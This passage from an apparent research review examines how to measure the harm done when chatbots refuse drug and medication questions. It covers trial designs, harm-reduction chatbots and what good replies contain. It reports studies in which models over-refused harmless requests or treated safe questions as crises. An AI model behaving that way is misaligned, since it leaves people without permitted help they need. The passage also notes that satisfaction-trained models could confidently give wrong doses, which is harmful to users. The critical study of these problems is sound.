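Poison centres and drug services see some people after their chat logs end. Staff could ask callers whether they had consulted a chatbot first, what it replied and where they went next. But, like the surveys of people who had stopped their medicines, this would miss anyone who decided not to act because of a refusal.

A comparison group would make these surveys more useful. Suppose a chatbot had refused 120 of 200 callers who asked it beforehand, and 80 of 200 clients of a drug-checking service who asked similar questions and were not poisoned. The odds of having been refused would then be 2.25 times as high among the callers. That would be worrying but not proof that refusals cause poisonings, because the callers may have asked about more dangerous combinations. Asking to see the conversations would help, since people forget exactly what they typed.

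### Before and after a change of policy

When a company changes how its model answers drug questions, researchers could look for a change in poisonings, but the effect would probably be too small to detect. Suppose a country's poison centres take 1,000 calls a month about a drug, one caller in 50 had asked a chatbot first, and better replies would prevent half of those cases. Calls would fall by ten a month, while chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 30. Even if researchers compared the full year before the change with the full year after, the fall would be 120 calls, against chance variation of about 150.

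As in the studies of naloxone laws, timing can confuse the results, because a new drug may reach the market in the same month as a new model. A new model also usually changes many things at once. GPT-5 introduced new abilities as well as safe completion, a new way of handling refusals, so nobody could credit a later fall in poisonings to safe completion alone. A company could measure the effect much better by introducing a single change in randomly chosen regions first.

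### What randomised trials have shown so far

The best template for a trial is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but the participants using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group.

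Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. People may not act well on a reply that scores highly, so tests that grade text probably overstate what a full answer achieves. The control group also shows directly how people do with the sources they would use instead of a chatbot. A study could add a refusal group for the same purpose, in which participants would receive a refusal, turn to their usual sources, and then decide what to do.

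Nobody in that trial was ill, which made it safe to run but limits what it shows about real decisions. Experiments on refusals have the same limitation. The participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred partial answers to other kinds of refusal, but they were playing assigned roles and judging single prewritten replies. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role.

Longer trials show that researchers can follow what people do in ordinary life, and what tends to go wrong:

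- In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients used a chatbot before a medical visit, and the researchers tracked their care three to six months later. The number of later visits didn't change, but an effect on medical tests persisted. The researchers couldn't tell whether one conversation had lasting influence or patients had gone on to use other AI tools.
- *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared an empathetic coaching chatbot with a plainer one, using step counts as an outcome. Eighteen participants failed to complete the six weeks.
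- The seven-week trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) had people log their meals daily, and paid them in vouchers that doubled in the final week. The researchers still had to retrain one of their models partway through.

### A trial that could be run

A trial of refusals could start with adults who are thinking about stopping a common antidepressant. They suit a trial because many will stop without help, stopping suddenly is a mistake but usually not a fatal one, and the medicine is legal. The trial would exclude people who also take benzodiazepines, have epilepsy or report suicidal thoughts, since an ethics committee would be right to forbid withholding information from them.

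Before any reply, participants would rate how likely they were to stop in the next month, from 0 to 10. This is the cheapest way to separate people who will act regardless from people who are undecided. The chatbot would then give each of them one of three replies, chosen at random:

| Group | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to advise on changing the medicine and suggests the prescriber |
| Partial answer | Explains why sudden stopping can cause withdrawal and which symptoms need urgent care |
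| Full answer | Adds guidance on reducing in steps, and on involving the prescriber |

Clinicians would write all three in advance, so the trial would measure the effect of withholding correct information. Researchers could later use accuracy tests to add the effect of wrong answers.

The ideal outcome would be serious harm, but it is too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

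n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who have the outcome in the two groups. The first three rows below use the invented risks from the break-even example, and the other two are also invented:

| Comparison | Share with the outcome | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, refusal and full answer | 1.4% and 0.8% | 4,700 |
| Serious harm, refusal and partial answer | 1.4% and 0.98% | 10,200 |
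| Serious harm, partial and full answer | 0.98% and 0.8% | 45,000 |
| Death, if one reply halves the risk | 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,000 |
| Stopping all at once, refusal and partial answer | 16% and 10% | 490 |

Stopping all at once within four weeks is therefore a usable intermediate outcome. It is common enough to count and is a causal step between the reply and the harm. Allowing for three comparisons between groups raises the number of people needed per group from 490 to about 650, and allowing for a quarter of participants dropping out raises it to about 870. The trial would need roughly 2,600 people in total, about twice as many as Bean and colleagues recruited. It might still fail to detect a difference between a partial answer and a full one if their effects are similar.

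The analysis would have to include everyone in each group, whether or not they stopped the medicine. If a refusal deterred cautious people from stopping and only reckless people went ahead, comparing just those who stopped would make refusal look worse than it is.

Researchers would contact participants after three days, one week and four weeks to ask what they had done, how they felt and whom else they had consulted. At six months, they would ask whether participants were glad of their decision, since staying on the medicine isn't always the better result. Fentanyl test strips changed behaviour without clearly preventing overdoses, so this trial should record withdrawal symptoms and emergency visits as well as behaviour, even if it is too small to show a clear effect on them.

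A similar trial about GHB would be much harder to justify. Researchers could recruit regular users at a drug service, where staff would give everyone the usual warnings in addition to the chatbot's reply. But it would be unethical to offer advice on taking GHB to curious people who have never tried it, just to count how many then do, so researchers could measure only that group's stated intentions. The effect on beginners is one of the most important numbers in the break-even test, and a trial is unlikely to measure it directly.

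### Consent and its side effects

Participants would have to know that some replies contain less information than others. Some participants would then look elsewhere more readily than ordinary users do, which would make refusal seem less harmful than it is. Hiding the purpose would avoid this, but it is hard to defend when the missing information concerns someone's safety. A fair compromise is to describe the three kinds of reply without telling people which one they got, and to send everyone the full information after four weeks. A clinician would call anyone who reported a danger sign before then, whatever their group.

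Companies routinely test different versions of their products on users, usually relying on the terms of use for permission. That might be enough for testing the wording of a referral, but not for randomly withholding a warning about seizures. If a company did withhold such warnings and found that refusals hurt people, its results would be strong evidence against it in a lawsuit.

### Who holds the data

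Finding out what happened after a conversation means matching the AI company's records with those of a hospital, poison centre or death registry, which requires knowing who the user was. *Beyond Simulations* used conversations from people who had agreed to share their data for research, with identifying details removed. A university review board exempted the study from full review partly because the researchers couldn't identify anyone, but this also meant they couldn't find out what happened to users afterwards. They also kept the transcripts private, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

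An independent body could link chat records to hospital records. The company would send it coded identities and the type of reply each person received, hospitals would send coded identities and diagnoses, and researchers would receive only the matched table. Someone could still be identified if the table listed a rare drug and a small town. Alternatively, people could download their own chat histories and give them to researchers, as the undergraduates in the study of student ChatGPT use did. Researchers wouldn't need the company's permission for this, but people who use illegal drugs may be the least willing to volunteer.

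People have reason to hesitate before sharing their chat logs with researchers, because a log of questions about GHB may be a record of a crime. In the United States, researchers can obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality, which lets them resist most legal demands for participants' data. The certificate covers the researchers' copy but not the original on the company's servers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants regulators to give researchers access to model outputs and safety-test data under clear privacy rules. That access would help researchers grade replies. To measure the harm of refusals, they would also need to know what users did next, and companies would have to record refusals that nobody complained about.

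## What should an answer contain, and when is refusal right?

Most people who have written about drug advice from chatbots think chatbots should answer some questions but not all. They disagree about which chatbots should answer and who should check the answers.

### Published proposals

In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Etkin and Joralemon propose a standard of care under which general chatbots would give safer-use information. To protect privacy, developers would watch for risk across all users instead of tracking individuals, because people who feel watched may not ask for help. But this rule could miss danger to an individual, which in Sam Nelson's case was clearest in 18 months of his own chats. A fair compromise is to let the chatbot use what a person has told it, without letting staff search for people who use drugs.

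Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano, in *Curated, Not Scraped*, published by the British charity DrugScience, don't think general chatbots should give harm-reduction advice at all. These models learn from text that mixes good advice with outdated guidance, jokes and marketing, and they deliver all of it in the same confident tone. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano would prefer a specialist tool with approved sources, excluded topics, a way to refer people to human help, and regular review.

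Both work for Substancy, which builds such a tool, so they are arguing for their own kind of product. They are right that someone should be able to inspect and correct what a chatbot draws on. But hundreds of millions of people already take health questions to ChatGPT, and a standard that only specialist tools could meet would leave nearly all of them with whatever answers ChatGPT happens to give.

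The International Network of People Who Use Drugs (INPUD) is also wary. Its communications lead, Lana Durjava, told Filter that AI "cannot be left to simply churn out replies" without some human vetting. She wants people who use drugs to take part at every stage, from design to evaluation. Nobody could vet every reply at ChatGPT's scale, so people would have to check a sample and take over the most dangerous conversations. Even that would let strangers read users' conversations about illegal drug use, which conflicts with the privacy that Etkin and Joralemon want to protect.

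Brenda Curtis, who worked on the 2024 study of answers to Reddit questions, sets the strictest limit on what an answer should contain. She told Filter that AI should not independently give guidance on medical detox or recommend medication. This would rule out giving the alprazolam patient a personal taper schedule, but not explaining why stopping suddenly is dangerous.

### How Drugbot works

Drugbot is a free chatbot for adults that Substancy built with Cranstoun, a British drug treatment charity. It covers only the UK. Professionals tested it before an early public version came out in December 2023.

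TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* describes how Drugbot works. One model sorts each question into a category, such as dosage or buying drugs, and Drugbot then answers from a fixed library. The library includes pages from DrugScience and several harm-reduction services, but also from Wikipedia and PsychonautWiki, which volunteers write. It is "curated" in the sense that someone chose and checked the pages, which were not necessarily written by experts.

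Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs. According to Filter, it also doesn't independently give detox guidance or recommend medication, and it directs people to human help if they mention signs of overdose risk, wounds or injecting for the first time. When the TalkingDrugs reporter asked about tapering off heroin, though, Drugbot gave some initial advice and suggested organisations to contact.

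Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time*, written by staff from Cranstoun and Substancy, describes a mistake Drugbot made. Swallowing many drugs is less harmful than injecting them, and Drugbot applied this to steroids because it lacked the information that steroids taken by mouth can damage the liver. The developers made it refuse all questions about steroids until they had added better information and tested it. Refusal was right here because they knew the answers were wrong and had a plan to fix them, but it would stop being right if they never carried out the plan.

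There is little evidence that Drugbot helps people. It answered more than 20,000 messages in ten months. A panel of harm-reduction experts rates anonymous conversations, but the article doesn't give the scores. People had used its service finder 735 times since August, but nobody reports how many then went to a service, and there seems to be no independent evaluation.

The article opens with a woman at a concert who has taken cocaine and asks Drugbot about adding MDMA. Drugbot advises against it, then lists precautions in case she goes ahead. She follows one and skips another because she has no water. If people follow only some of the precautions they are given, a reply should put the most important one first.

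The evidence for other specialist tools has similar gaps. Toxibot, an Argentinian service on WhatsApp, had about 30,000 users in its first year and can look up local drug-checking results. The association that runs it warns that it doesn't control the underlying AI model's replies.

*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for patients in addiction treatment. A safety model reads each message first. If the message looks dangerous, Suzy sends a scripted reply with ways to reach a person. If the risk is unclear, it asks a follow-up question. Asking first is better than choosing immediately between answering and refusing, because the reply to one question, such as "Have you been drinking?", can settle which is right.

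Four experts helped train the safety model by judging whether sample messages needed a safety warning. Each expert judged a different set of 50, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. The eight patients who tried Suzy used an older, scripted version, and nobody has measured its effect on drug use.

### What three good replies would contain

The right content depends on the person's situation. This table applies the evidence so far to three common ones, although nobody has tested these replies on users:

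| | Running out of a benzodiazepine | Has already mixed drugs | Treating an infection without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent danger | Seizures after stopping suddenly | Breathing that slows or stops, sometimes hours later | An infection that spreads, or a bad reaction to the medicine |
| Signs that need emergency help | A seizure, confusion, hallucinations | Not waking up, slow or irregular breathing, blue or grey lips, a seizure, chest pain | Trouble breathing, a swollen face or throat, confusion, fever with fast-spreading redness |
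| Realistic routes to help | The old prescriber's practice, a pharmacist, urgent care | An ambulance, a poison centre, a sober person in the room | A pharmacist, a nurse helpline, a low-cost clinic |
| Personal dosing advice | No schedule, but help with getting a prescription | None, including for remedies | Only the directions on a medicine sold without prescription |

#### Running out of a sedative

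The current American guidance, *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes from ten medical and professional societies. It advises clinicians not to stop benzodiazepines abruptly in anyone likely to be physically dependent on them. Clinicians should fit the taper to the patient, check for withdrawal symptoms after each reduction, and slow down or pause if the symptoms are significant. Some patients need to taper in hospital or residential care, and a full taper can take months or years.

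The evidence behind this advice is weak. Most of the recommendations are based on clinical consensus, and the three that draw on research rely on ten low-quality studies. *Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Butler and Salisbury-Afshar, 2026), a summary for family doctors, adds that stopping suddenly is especially risky with short-acting benzodiazepines such as alprazolam.

The guideline gives a typical starting pace for a taper, which any chatbot could repeat, but the pace is only useful if someone is watching the patient and can change it. Knowing the pace also doesn't solve the alprazolam patient's main problem, which is that no one would prescribe the months of tablets a taper requires.

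The most useful thing a chatbot could do for this patient is help them get a prescription. It could draft a short note for an urgent care doctor that lists the drug, the dose, how long the patient has taken it, when it will run out, any past seizures and the date of the next appointment. In the note, the patient could request enough medicine to last until that appointment and explain that they are physically dependent, which Brunner and colleagues distinguish from addiction. They cite an estimate that only 1.5% of people who use benzodiazepines have a use disorder, but a doctor may suspect one when a stranger asks for Xanax.

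The patient may still fail to find a prescriber. Brunner and colleagues warn that poor tapering can push people to the illegal market, where counterfeit pills often contain fentanyl. A chatbot could reasonably tell a patient without a prescriber that reducing gradually is safer than taking the usual dose until the tablets run out, point to the guideline, and keep urging the patient to find a clinician. Working out a personal schedule is riskier, because the patient may treat it as a prescription and keep following it even as symptoms get worse.

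This reasoning applies only to someone who is about to lose their supply, which Bowen Wan was not.

#### Having already mixed drugs

Someone who has already mixed drugs needs the signs of an emergency in the first lines of the reply, before any questions, because they may be too drowsy to read further.

The reply should also treat the user's account of what they took as a guess. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano point out that European authorities registered seven new synthetic opioids in 2024, all nitazenes, a family of drugs that can be stronger than fentanyl. A person who thinks they took a sleeping pill may have taken one of these. If they are hard to wake and someone has naloxone, it makes sense to use it even if nobody meant to take an opioid, because naloxone does little harm to someone who hasn't taken one.

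Some people won't call an ambulance because they are afraid of the police. Etkin and Joralemon mention Good Samaritan laws, which give some legal protection to people who seek help during an overdose. A chatbot that knows the user's location could mention the local law in one sentence.

The reply shouldn't suggest another drug to relieve the symptoms, even with conditions attached, because the drugs already in the person's body are unknown. It also shouldn't reassure someone just because they feel fine, since some drugs take hours to reach their full effect.

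#### Treating oneself without access to care

When someone can't see a doctor, an AI should first ask why, because cost, opening hours, immigration status and embarrassment have different solutions. Talking to a pharmacist is free, and someone who has only thought of the emergency department may be able to afford a clinic that charges by income.

A chatbot can't tell whether a person's infection is bacterial or whether their leftover antibiotics would treat it. It should explain this and describe the symptoms that make delaying medical care dangerous. If the person is going to take the tablets anyway, it should ask about allergies, pregnancy and other medicines. These questions could prevent a severe reaction, and the chatbot can ask them without choosing a dose.

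### When a narrower reply is right

A chatbot should sometimes hold back more than usual, but there is almost never a reason to leave out the emergency signs.

Age is the most obvious reason for giving less information. The benzodiazepine guideline doesn't cover patients under 18, so a chatbot can't simply apply it to a teenager. Teenagers are also more likely to be asking before they have tried a drug, so an answer is more likely to lead them to use it. A chatbot should tell them the dangers and the emergency signs, but not doses or how to get an effect. But a 15-year-old whose friend won't wake up needs the same instructions as an adult. Since a chatbot often doesn't know a user's age, its standard warnings should be suitable for a teenager.

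Intoxication is a reason to give a shorter reply, because a person who is high may overlook a condition in the third sentence or forget what they have already taken. So ChatGPT's condition about alcohol was poor protection for Nelson on his last night.

Requests for a stronger effect are different because even an accurate answer can add to the harm by raising the quantity people use, which is part of MacCoun's formula. But people sometimes combine these requests with safety questions. Nelson's first question, about getting a strong high from kratom without overdosing, was both safety-seeking and facilitation-seeking in Etkin and Joralemon's terms. A chatbot could decline to give an amount for a strong high and still answer the part about overdose.

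A model should withhold advice that depends on something it can't check if a wrong guess could be fatal. For example, it shouldn't suggest a dose for a street pill, because it can't know what the pill contains. The refusal can still warn the person if it gives the reason, such as "Nobody can give you a safe amount, because neither of us knows what is in this tablet," instead of only "I can't help with that."

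### Self-harm

Harm reduction assumes that people want to avoid harm. Someone who wants to die could use information about a lethal dose to kill themselves, and a more accurate answer makes death more likely. This is the strongest case for refusing a specific question, even if the person is likely to act anyway.

The same question can come from very different people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous. For most people this is a sensible safety question, but giving a specific dose could endanger a user who is depressed.

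One test used 1,507 requests that would be risky for a user with a particular profile, such as a health condition or a criminal record, and 429 that were harmless for the users making them. On average, 18 models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of them, but it also refused about three in ten of the harmless ones. Newer models have since replaced all 18 models.

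The scoring is too cautious because it treats refusal as the only safe reply. A depressed person who takes zolpidem still needs to know not to drink with it. A better reply would explain that taking more than the prescribed amount can be dangerous, especially with alcohol or opioids, and that anyone who has done so should call a poison centre now. It would also ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. This would give a worried parent what they need without giving a suicidal person a specific dose. The test's judge could only label a reply as refusing or fulfilling the request, so it couldn't properly credit a reply like this.

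Harm reduction for self-injury without suicidal intent is more contested. Some clinicians accept that a patient will go on injuring themselves for a while and teach them to care for the wounds, while others think this condones the behaviour. Clinicians who teach wound care know the patient and will see them again, which may not be true of a chatbot. A chatbot can reasonably explain how to clean a wound and when to get stitches, and decline to advise on how to cause one.

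People may also reject a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests 11 chatbots with users who have suicidal thoughts and turn down outside help up to ten times. The researchers measure how long each chatbot keeps recommending help, whether it asks what is stopping the user from seeking help, and whether it asks if the user is safe. These are better measures than checking for a helpline number in the first reply. Someone who once had a bad experience with a helpline is unlikely to call just because a chatbot has given the number five times.

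### Users who leave things out or lie

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tested how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of advice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money, and an LLM judge rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user, but the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given a description of a highly vulnerable user, for example someone poor, ill and isolated.

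The researchers then added up to five personal facts to each question. One version used the facts users thought they would be most likely to mention, and another used the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version closed the gap. Human experts didn't check the judge's ratings on a large scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

This suggests that chatbots should ask for important facts instead of waiting for users to volunteer them. For drugs, a few questions cover much of the risk: what else the person has taken, whether they are alone, and whether they have ever had a seizure.

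A chatbot could also use what it learned in earlier conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does something similar when scoring real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers build a profile from each user's earlier chats and rate later health advice for that person. The profile keeps lasting traits and drops one-off events and plans. A profile of someone like Wan would probably include her epilepsy but could leave out her plan to stop treating it.

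Some users will lie, for example by claiming to be a nurse. A developer can decide how much to trust a claim by considering what would happen if it were false. A layperson who poses as a nurse to learn the signs of withdrawal does no harm, but a suicidal person who does so to learn a lethal dose could die. Claims that call for a more cautious answer, such as being pregnant or having epilepsy, are safer to believe because few people have a reason to invent them.

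Information that only professionals should have belongs in products that check who is logging in. If everyone can get the basic warnings, fewer people will need to lie to get them.

### How to word a refusal

For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used an LLM judge to classify the 3,200 replies. The models declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the company's rules. Only 39% supplied a useful alternative, such as safer information, although 55% offered to help with something else.

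Many of the requests were for help with violent crimes, and disapproval makes sense there. But about 40% of the refusals on suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, also described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to disapproval, but telling someone who asks about GHB that the question is improper gives them no useful information.

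In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusals kinder by instructing a model to decline warmly, suggest a self-help step, name outside sources of help and end with something hopeful. On 500 test requests, the model's average score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of replies naming outside help rose from 65% to 95%. But on a separate test of safe questions that only sound dangerous, the model refused 24% with the instructions and 13% without them.

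After training on example refusals, the same model almost always refused and referred people to help, but its replies were less relevant, and it sometimes treated harmless questions as crises.

A bigger problem for harm reduction is that the scoring gives a quarter of the marks for refusing and none specifically for safety warnings. On a question about GHB, a warm refusal that never warns against mixing it with alcohol could get full marks, while a careful answer that includes the warning could lose a quarter of them. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that their scores aren't direct evidence of whether users end up safer.

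In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people preferred partial answers, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made almost no difference. But the paper defined a partial answer as a deliberately vague reply that doesn't admit to withholding anything. A vague reply about tapering could be dangerous, because the reader might take it for complete advice. A chatbot should state what it has left out, even if users like the reply less.

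User satisfaction is a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people rated correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to general questions. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. A company that trained its chatbot on satisfaction ratings like these could end up with one that confidently gives wrong doses instead of honestly refusing.
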